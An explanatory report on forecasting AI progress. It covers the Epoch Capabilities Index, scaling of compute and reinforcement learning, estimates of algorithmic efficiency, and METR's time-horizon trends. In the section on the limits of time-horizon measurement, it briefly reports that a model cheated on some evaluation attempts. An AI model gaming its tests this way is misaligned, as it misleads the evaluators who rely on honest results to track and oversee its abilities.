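Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test results instead of error. They borrowed from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets an ability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

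score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced those scores. Overlaps between benchmarks put the models on one scale, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

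The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of this fit. Only differences between abilities affect the predicted scores, so Epoch AI has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page describes the current version as a Bayesian fit that also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The fit doesn't use dates or compute figures, so any relation between the ECI and compute is an empirical finding.

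Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI sets visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points on the ECI to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

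Cunningham and colleagues regressed the ECI on ln(compute) across the models in Epoch's data and got a slope of about 6.5 points. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten times the training compute is associated with about 15 more points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ten times the compute would then be associated with about three doublings, or a time horizon about eight times as long.

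The same slope is relevant to the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly, because steady growth in ability can look gradual on one test and abrupt on another. If ability rises by 6.5 points per unit of ln(compute), raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 200 times as much compute on WeirdML but only about eight times as much on ARC-AGI.

A forecaster can't use the index to predict scores on a new benchmark until some models have started to succeed on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Some Claude models, for example, score higher than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images.

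### Why the slope may be too steep

The figure of 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute alone. Newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so a regression on compute alone counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing models within the same family, which share data and training methods and differ mainly in size. On their original scale, the slope averaged 0.168 in three families of Meta's Llama models, compared with 0.22 across all models with known compute. They consider the higher figure biased upwards.

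These slopes are roughly 4 and 5 ECI points per unit of ln(compute) when converted with the two anchor models. Ten times the compute then adds about 9 points within a family, compared with 15 under the steeper slope. If the time horizon doubles every 5 points, it grows three- to fourfold instead of eightfold.

This bias could more than double the estimated slope. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is 1.5 units of ln(compute), and each unit really adds 4 points of ability. Better algorithms add another 7 points a year, which is about what the central estimate in Ho and colleagues' paper implies. Ability then rises by 13 points a year. If every model sat exactly on these trends, the regression slope would be 13 divided by 1.5, or nearly 9, instead of 4. Real models released in the same year differ a lot in size, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

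I would not put much weight on the lower figure either.

The three families contain only four models each, and their slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. But a forecaster who uses 6.5 and then adds a separate allowance for better algorithms counts some of the progress twice.

### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla law describes pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with much more reinforcement learning than they used to. This can make a model far better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the Chinchilla law, which predicts text error, does not capture the gain.

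Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. From DeepSeek's share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would raise total training compute by about a third, and a second tenfold increase would more than triple it.

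Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this phase. They measured the pass rate on problems held out from training and fitted an S-curve:

p = p₀ + (p_max − p₀) / (1 + (x_mid / x)^B)

Here x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, p₀ is the starting pass rate and p_max is the ceiling. x_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has been made, and B sets how steep the curve is. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the team found that an S-curve gave more stable fits than a power law.

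They tested the curve by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and used it to predict results over the next 50,000. The actual results stayed close to the prediction. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits, where the results were less regular.

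The ceiling depended on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while several other popular changes mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Some recipes that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot. The base model matters even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a larger model in the same study overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So p_max is a limit for one model, recipe and set of problems, and is weak evidence of where AI as a whole will level off.

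*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. An invented example shows why they are so hard to tell apart. Suppose the pass rate starts at 25%, the ceiling is 61% and B is 1, and draw a straight line that touches the S-curve at its midpoint:

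| Compute, relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 58% | 64% |
| 100 | 61% | 84% |

In the 2026 experiments, extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning. The choice of curve hardly matters over that range, but it does matter for the tenfold increases in compute that developers have been making.

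Public evidence about the largest models is thin, and Cunningham and colleagues describe scaling laws for reinforcement learning as largely unpublished. Reinforcement learning is already affecting forecasts. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. It cautions that the speed-up may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works less well on them.

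### Compute at the time of use

Users can also get better results after training by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a reliable checker picks out the correct answer, 22 attempts raise the success rate to 90%. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, it takes about 230. Without a checker, extra attempts help much less, because someone still has to work out which answer is right.

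Forecasters want to know how much compute at the time of use can be replaced by more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study by Epoch AI to estimate that one extra ECI point has the same effect as 16% to 35% more compute at the time of use. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, it would have the same effect as multiplying compute at the time of use by about nine to ninety. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines studies with different tasks and generations of models.

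The exchange rate matters for the ECI too, because benchmark scores depend on how much compute the tester allows for each answer. A longer reasoning budget raises a model's score without changing its training compute. The slope of a line fitted to ability against training compute can therefore overstate the effect of training, because some of the gains require extra compute every time the model runs.

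## How are compute and algorithmic progress measured and projected?

To project effective compute, a forecaster needs growth rates for training compute, T, and algorithmic efficiency, A. Outsiders can estimate T from chips and training time. They cannot observe A, so they use a method from economics and infer it from the improvement that compute does not explain.

### The Solow residual

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow wanted to know how much of a country's growth came from having more machines and workers. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year, capital (machines and buildings) by 4% and the workforce by 1%. If the elasticity of output is 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, the two inputs account for 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9% growth. Economists call the remaining 1.1% the Solow residual and usually interpret it as technical progress. But because it is calculated by subtraction,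 it also includes the effects of any inputs that the economist left out or measured badly.

Cunningham and colleagues explain in an appendix that AI forecasters do the same. They use a scaling law to calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, then divide that by the compute the developer used. If the old methods would have needed 13.5 times last year's compute and the developer used 4.5 times last year's, efficiency has tripled. If forecasters estimate that the developer used only three times as much, they calculate a 4.5-fold gain in efficiency, so underestimating T leads them to overestimate A.

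### Counting compute without disclosure

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count, N, and the number of tokens it was trained on, D, outsiders can estimate its training compute, T, as about 6ND. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Leading developers now rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders count chips instead. For example, in a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI say they believe xAI trained Grok 3, released that February, on about 80,000 graphics processors.

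If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed, three months of training comes to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations and six months to 5 × 10²⁶. This twofold difference has little effect on the estimated long-run growth rate. Grok 3 came out 4.75 years after GPT-3 and used roughly 800 to 1,600 times the compute, which implies growth of 4.1- to 4.7-fold a year. That agrees with the estimate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is based on many more models.

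Over a single year, the same twofold uncertainty could turn true growth of 4.5-fold into an estimate of 2.3 or 9, so the lack of recent data matters. Cunningham and colleagues say data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and they ask AI companies for new figures. The number of chips a company owns isn't enough to determine how much compute it used to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A new model may also reuse an old base model. Sevilla and Edelman describe Grok 4 as Grok 3 plus reinforcement learning, and think the addition took less compute than Grok 3.

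### Estimates from three to sixty

Before anyone had estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in language models, forecasters used an estimate from image recognition. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, for instance, has a default of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, which the user can adjust.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, replaced the borrowed figure. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on standard texts, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which time makes each parameter and each token count for more:

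N_eff = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of A. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three.

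Ho and colleagues' estimates, compounded from 2014 to 2023, imply that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They were rightly wary of this number. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, so the data cannot cleanly separate their effects.

The threefold figure covers only text prediction and excludes everything developers do after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Estimates that include this later work are higher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year for the whole process, while Anson Ho estimates tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in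 2025.

In the Rosetta Stone paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress improves scores as much as a sixfold increase in compute. They used their average slope within the Llama families, 0.168 per unit of ln(compute), to remove the effect of compute from the scores of leading models. The remainder still rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 units of ln(compute), and e^1.77 is about 6. The result depends heavily on the slope. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, because a weaker effect of compute means that more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Across the families, the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

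The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The author picked several levels of ability and, for each, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slopes, averaged using weights the author chose by judgement, imply that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. Three of the levels the author cites in the discussion gave lower rates, of 16- to 26-fold a year.

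Matching a level of performance is easier than reaching it first. The first model to reach it may have used more compute than necessary, and later developers know that the level is attainable and roughly how to attain it. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation, and the large model's compute is not counted in the small model's total. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes distilled models for this reason. Newer models may also owe part of their scores to longer reasoning at the time of use, or to training aimed at the benchmarks. The 60-fold figure may describe how quickly followers close a gap, but multiplying it by the growth of the largest training runs would be a mistake.

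Better training data may account for much of the residual at the frontier too. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI developers. He thinks it plausible that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year, but says he lacks the data to be sure. If he is right, part of measured algorithmic progress comes from data that developers buy, which should be counted as an input alongside compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds progress of only 1.6-fold a year. This fits Beren's claim but doesn't prove it, since fixing model size also removes any gain that appears only in larger models.

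The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to projected effective compute. These figures assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 3.2 months | 450,000-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 970,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 27-fold | 2.5 months | 14 million-fold |
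| 10-fold | 45-fold | 2.2 months | 185 million-fold |

The choice of estimate makes much less difference to projected ability than the last column suggests, because all these estimates have to fit the same past progress. If efficiency grew faster than people thought, then each tenfold increase in effective compute must have added less ability. A forecaster who uses the 45-fold figure with a slope fitted to the 13.5-fold figure will predict far too much ability.

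### Gains that grow with scale

The arithmetic so far treats A and T as separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by swapping modern training improvements out of a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed. Most single changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the team measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold.

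The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew as the team trained larger models, reaching 29-fold within the range of their experiments. The gains from newer refinements of the Transformer did not grow this way. When the team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. That gain is the product of three factors: 352 from the Transformer scaled according to the 2020 advice, 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and text, and 2.6 from everything else. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

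Two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which is somewhat below the usual threefold.

The residual can therefore grow without any new invention, depending on which model is the baseline. Suppose developers train a modern Transformer with a "mixture of experts" (a network that uses only part of itself for each token) and change nothing from year to year except how much they spend on it. Efficiency relative to the LSTM still appears to grow by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens with compute. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the efficiency gain stays at a constant factor of two.

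The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is several orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained. The team found little guidance on tuning LSTMs and admits that better tuning might have helped them. Still, the two big changes keep a majority share when the team varies the difference in exponents by 25% either way. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also describes the Transformer as a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. The older data are consistent with the result too. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their 2024 model in which the scaling exponents themselves change, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well as the version they chose.

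### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for ability, C. The conventional one is C = A·T, where better algorithms help at any amount of compute. The alternative, which they offer as an extreme case, is

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Here algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, ability is stuck at T² until someone trains a larger model.

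Suppose that A quadruples every year, while T quadruples for two years and then stops:

| Year | T | A | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 256 |

Up to year 2, the formulas agree exactly. A forecaster who calculates C/T in either world finds that the residual quadruples each year, and concludes that ability would keep quadrupling on fixed compute. But in the second world, ability stops growing once compute is fixed. The forecaster could not have foreseen this from data collected while compute grew steadily, however much they had.

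Cunningham and colleagues themselves give a good reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed compute budget, they (or an AI doing their job) would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. It is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method may look useless or even harmful until someone tries it at scale, so a shortage of compute could also prevent its discovery.

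### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known projection of combined compute and algorithmic progress is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He projected that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year and 10,000-fold in four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting a trained model use tools, reason step by step and act on its own. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken a similar number of orders of magnitude, so he expected another improvement of that size by 2027, and thought it plausible that models could then do an AI researcher's job.

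Tenfold a year is a moderate figure, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use the same figure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker when it moves from orders of magnitude to jobs, because he had to judge the size of a leap by eye. Unhobbling is also easy to count twice. A forecaster can reasonably add it to the threefold estimate, which covers only pretraining, but the tenfold estimate covers the whole process and already includes much of it.

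In their 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI consider what has driven growth in compute and expect it to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold, mainly because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Run times had been rising by 30% a year or more, but a run that starts earlier uses older chips and methods. For a run that must end on a given date, effective compute is proportional to L·e^(−gL), where L is its length in years and g is the combined growth rate of chips and methods. A length of 1/g maximizes effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI computing power. If efficiency grows threefold a year, g is ln 9.9 = 2.29 and the best length is about five months. If efficiency grows tenfold, the best length is about three and a half months. Sevilla and Edelman themselves consider three to six months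 reasonable.

Even so, they expect a training run of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which they describe as a thousand times larger than the runs of 2025. A thousandfold increase in five years requires fourfold growth each year, which is above their slower rate. Starting from the Grok 3 estimate above, the increase is only 200- to 400-fold and requires 2.9- to 3.3-fold growth each year, which is just about consistent with that rate.

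### Chips, power and data

A six-month run of 10²⁹ operations would occupy about 16 million chips of the kind assumed for Grok 3, or 200 times as many as xAI used. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be nearly 400 times larger after five years, so there could be enough chips. Supplying the power looks harder. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 16 million chips would draw 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Chips that do five times as much work per watt would reduce this to between 4 and 5 gigawatts, which is still a lot of power to connect at one site, or even across several.

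Local opposition is already stopping some building. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback, and $85 billion worth over three years. (Even where there is power and land, someone has to be willing to pay.)

Data might run short as well. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁹ operations needs a model with 29 trillion parameters and 580 trillion tokens of text, 400 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Developers can reduce the need for text by putting more of the compute into reinforcement learning, and they may also learn to get more from each token. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better use of data contributed several times as much to progress as better use of parameters. But their method cannot distinguish between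 models that learn more from the same text and models trained on better text, and only the first would clearly ease a shortage.

How much a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress depends on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale, which is disputed. In the earlier central figures, the ECI rises by 13 points a year, 7 from better algorithms and 6 from compute growing 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 2.75-fold and algorithmic gains are unaffected, the ECI rises by 11 points a year. If those gains depend entirely on scale, they slow in the same proportion as compute growth, and the ECI rises by just under 9 points a year.

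## How are measured abilities extrapolated over time?

Projecting abilities from effective compute takes several conversions, each with its own error. Many forecasters instead plot measured ability against each model's release date. The best-known such plot is METR's, which tracks the time horizon.

### From human times to a trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. A person can do 66 of them in 30 seconds or less, for example picking out the one shell script in a list of file names. Another 97 take a person between 1 minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A computer can score all of them.

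The team first timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made over 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean (the average on a log scale) of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated t for the 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve to the success rate p:

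p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long the task takes humans instead of on the models' own results.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work unattended for two hours.

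The last step is a linear regression of ln h on release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. According to the fitted line, it doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days.

The slope of this line is more certain than its height. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too. Correcting the error would make the forecast dates 23 months later, at 207 days per doubling, but would not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test for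 one bias that would affect the slope. If the people who tried the hardest tasks were also the fastest workers, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

### Which years to fit

METR (2026) revised its tasks in January of that year, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. These are the main results, with two later models added:

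| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, so changing the tasks alone raised it by more than 50%.

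On the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table below shows what each slope implies. Its last column shows when the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.5.

| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (original tasks) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | September 2028 |
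| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

A short window reflects current conditions better but makes the slope much less certain. If models come out at an even rate, halving the window makes the slope's standard error 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many points and they span half the time. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend line for 2024 and 2025, which rested on seven models. Estimates for 2024 alone also differ. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, while Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the part of 2025 he had data for.

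Most of the long window, by contrast, predates developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, so if the slope changed in 2024, the 207-day average is out of date. METR says the trend is also somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It did not re-measure models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so nobody can compare the old and new slopes over the whole period.

Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, provides a small test of the three slopes. By then, they would have taken the horizon to 6.8, 7.8 or 9.4 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a measured value of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This counts against the 207-day line, although one model with a wide error range can't settle the slope.

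### Where the scale runs out

METR publishes new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans take for just five of them. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the original tasks.

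The logistic curve makes the problem worse for stronger models. Suppose that the longest tasks take 16 hours and that β is 0.86. The estimated horizon then depends on the success rate on those tasks as follows:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours |
| 70% | 43 hours |
| 80% | 80 hours |
| 90% | 205 hours |

With ten such tasks, one more success can more than double the estimate. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, which steadies the estimate a little, but shorter tasks can't help much once a model solves nearly all of them. This is why METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. The estimate can also change a lot depending on how METR scores a handful of attempts. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust.

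Forecasters can get a cleaner trend line by leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does, following METR's rule. But this excludes models because they scored high, so the only recent models left in the fit are those that scored lower. That tends to flatten the slope and makes an acceleration that began in 2026 very hard to detect.

METR's main remedy has been to write longer tasks. It published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still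 improving exponentially, but results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. The human times for many of the new tasks are estimates, so the top of the scale now depends more on researchers' guesses about how long people would take.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index over time

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it can still measure progress after any one of them saturates. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and around 15 points a year after. The rate has since been steady. In data up to September 2026, the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months later. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows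 a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 5 points, a rise of 14 to 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every 122 to 130 days. That matches METR's trend since 2023 but is slower than its trend since 2024. This is only a partial check, because the two measures share some models and test similar skills.

Growth in effective compute can explain the current pace only if efficiency is improving faster than the usual threefold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. With the within-family slope of about 4 points per unit of ln(compute), the index should then rise by only 10 points a year. For the index to rise by 14 or 15 points, effective compute has to grow 33- to 43-fold, which requires efficiency to improve seven- to ninefold. The same calculation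 for the years before April 2024 gives an efficiency improvement of only 1.6-fold a year.

On these assumptions, steady growth in effective compute cannot explain why the trend steepened in 2024. Something else sped up, and the arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate. This check is loose, though, because forecasters can fit almost any pace by choosing among estimates of efficiency progress.

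A steady public trend could also hide faster progress inside companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers looked at Anthropic's internal results, including those for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding that progress on Anthropic's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

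As with the time horizon, the result depends on which models go into the fit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts the acceleration but grants that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of slope. He argues that this reading fails when internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had a model redraw METR's graph in several ways. METR's recent trend line climbs 29 points a year, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well.

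METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't test these alternatives properly. The most capable public models don't show a doubling in the pace of progress so far. If Anthropic's index is right, the doubling should appear as the unreleased models come out.

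### S-curves instead of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the time horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted two alternatives to an exponential curve. The simpler one is a single S-curve over time, whose inflection point, where growth on a linear scale is fastest, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

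The other model separates a base ability from the reasoning ability that developers began to add in late 2024:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this reading, base models were already levelling off when reasoning training arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising. The argument for multiplying the two is that reasoning is useless without a good base model and greatly improves a model that has one.

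These are the errors for the 15 models, along with the number of parameters that describe each trend:

| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Single S-curve | 3 | 27 |
| S-curves for base and reasoning | 6 | 204 |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 6 | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had fitted it to, which limits what the S-curves' apparently easy win can show. They say that the comparison with METR's line is not rigorous, because their combined model has more parameters. They add that the single S-curve and METR's line minimise different errors. METR's regression minimises errors in ln h, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. The table uses errors in h itself, so the few newest models determine almost all of the total. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256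 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds less than 0.1.

The last row gives another reason to be cautious about the table, which compares fitting procedures as much as curve shapes. The two-exponential model in that row can reproduce METR's line almost exactly with γ₂ close to zero, so it should fit at least as well. Its error is eight times larger because the researchers fitted it to individual task results but scored it on horizons.

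Models released since then have ruled out the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. The horizon was then around two hours on the original tasks, so the ceiling would be about four hours, or perhaps six on METR's revised tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint appeared, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16.

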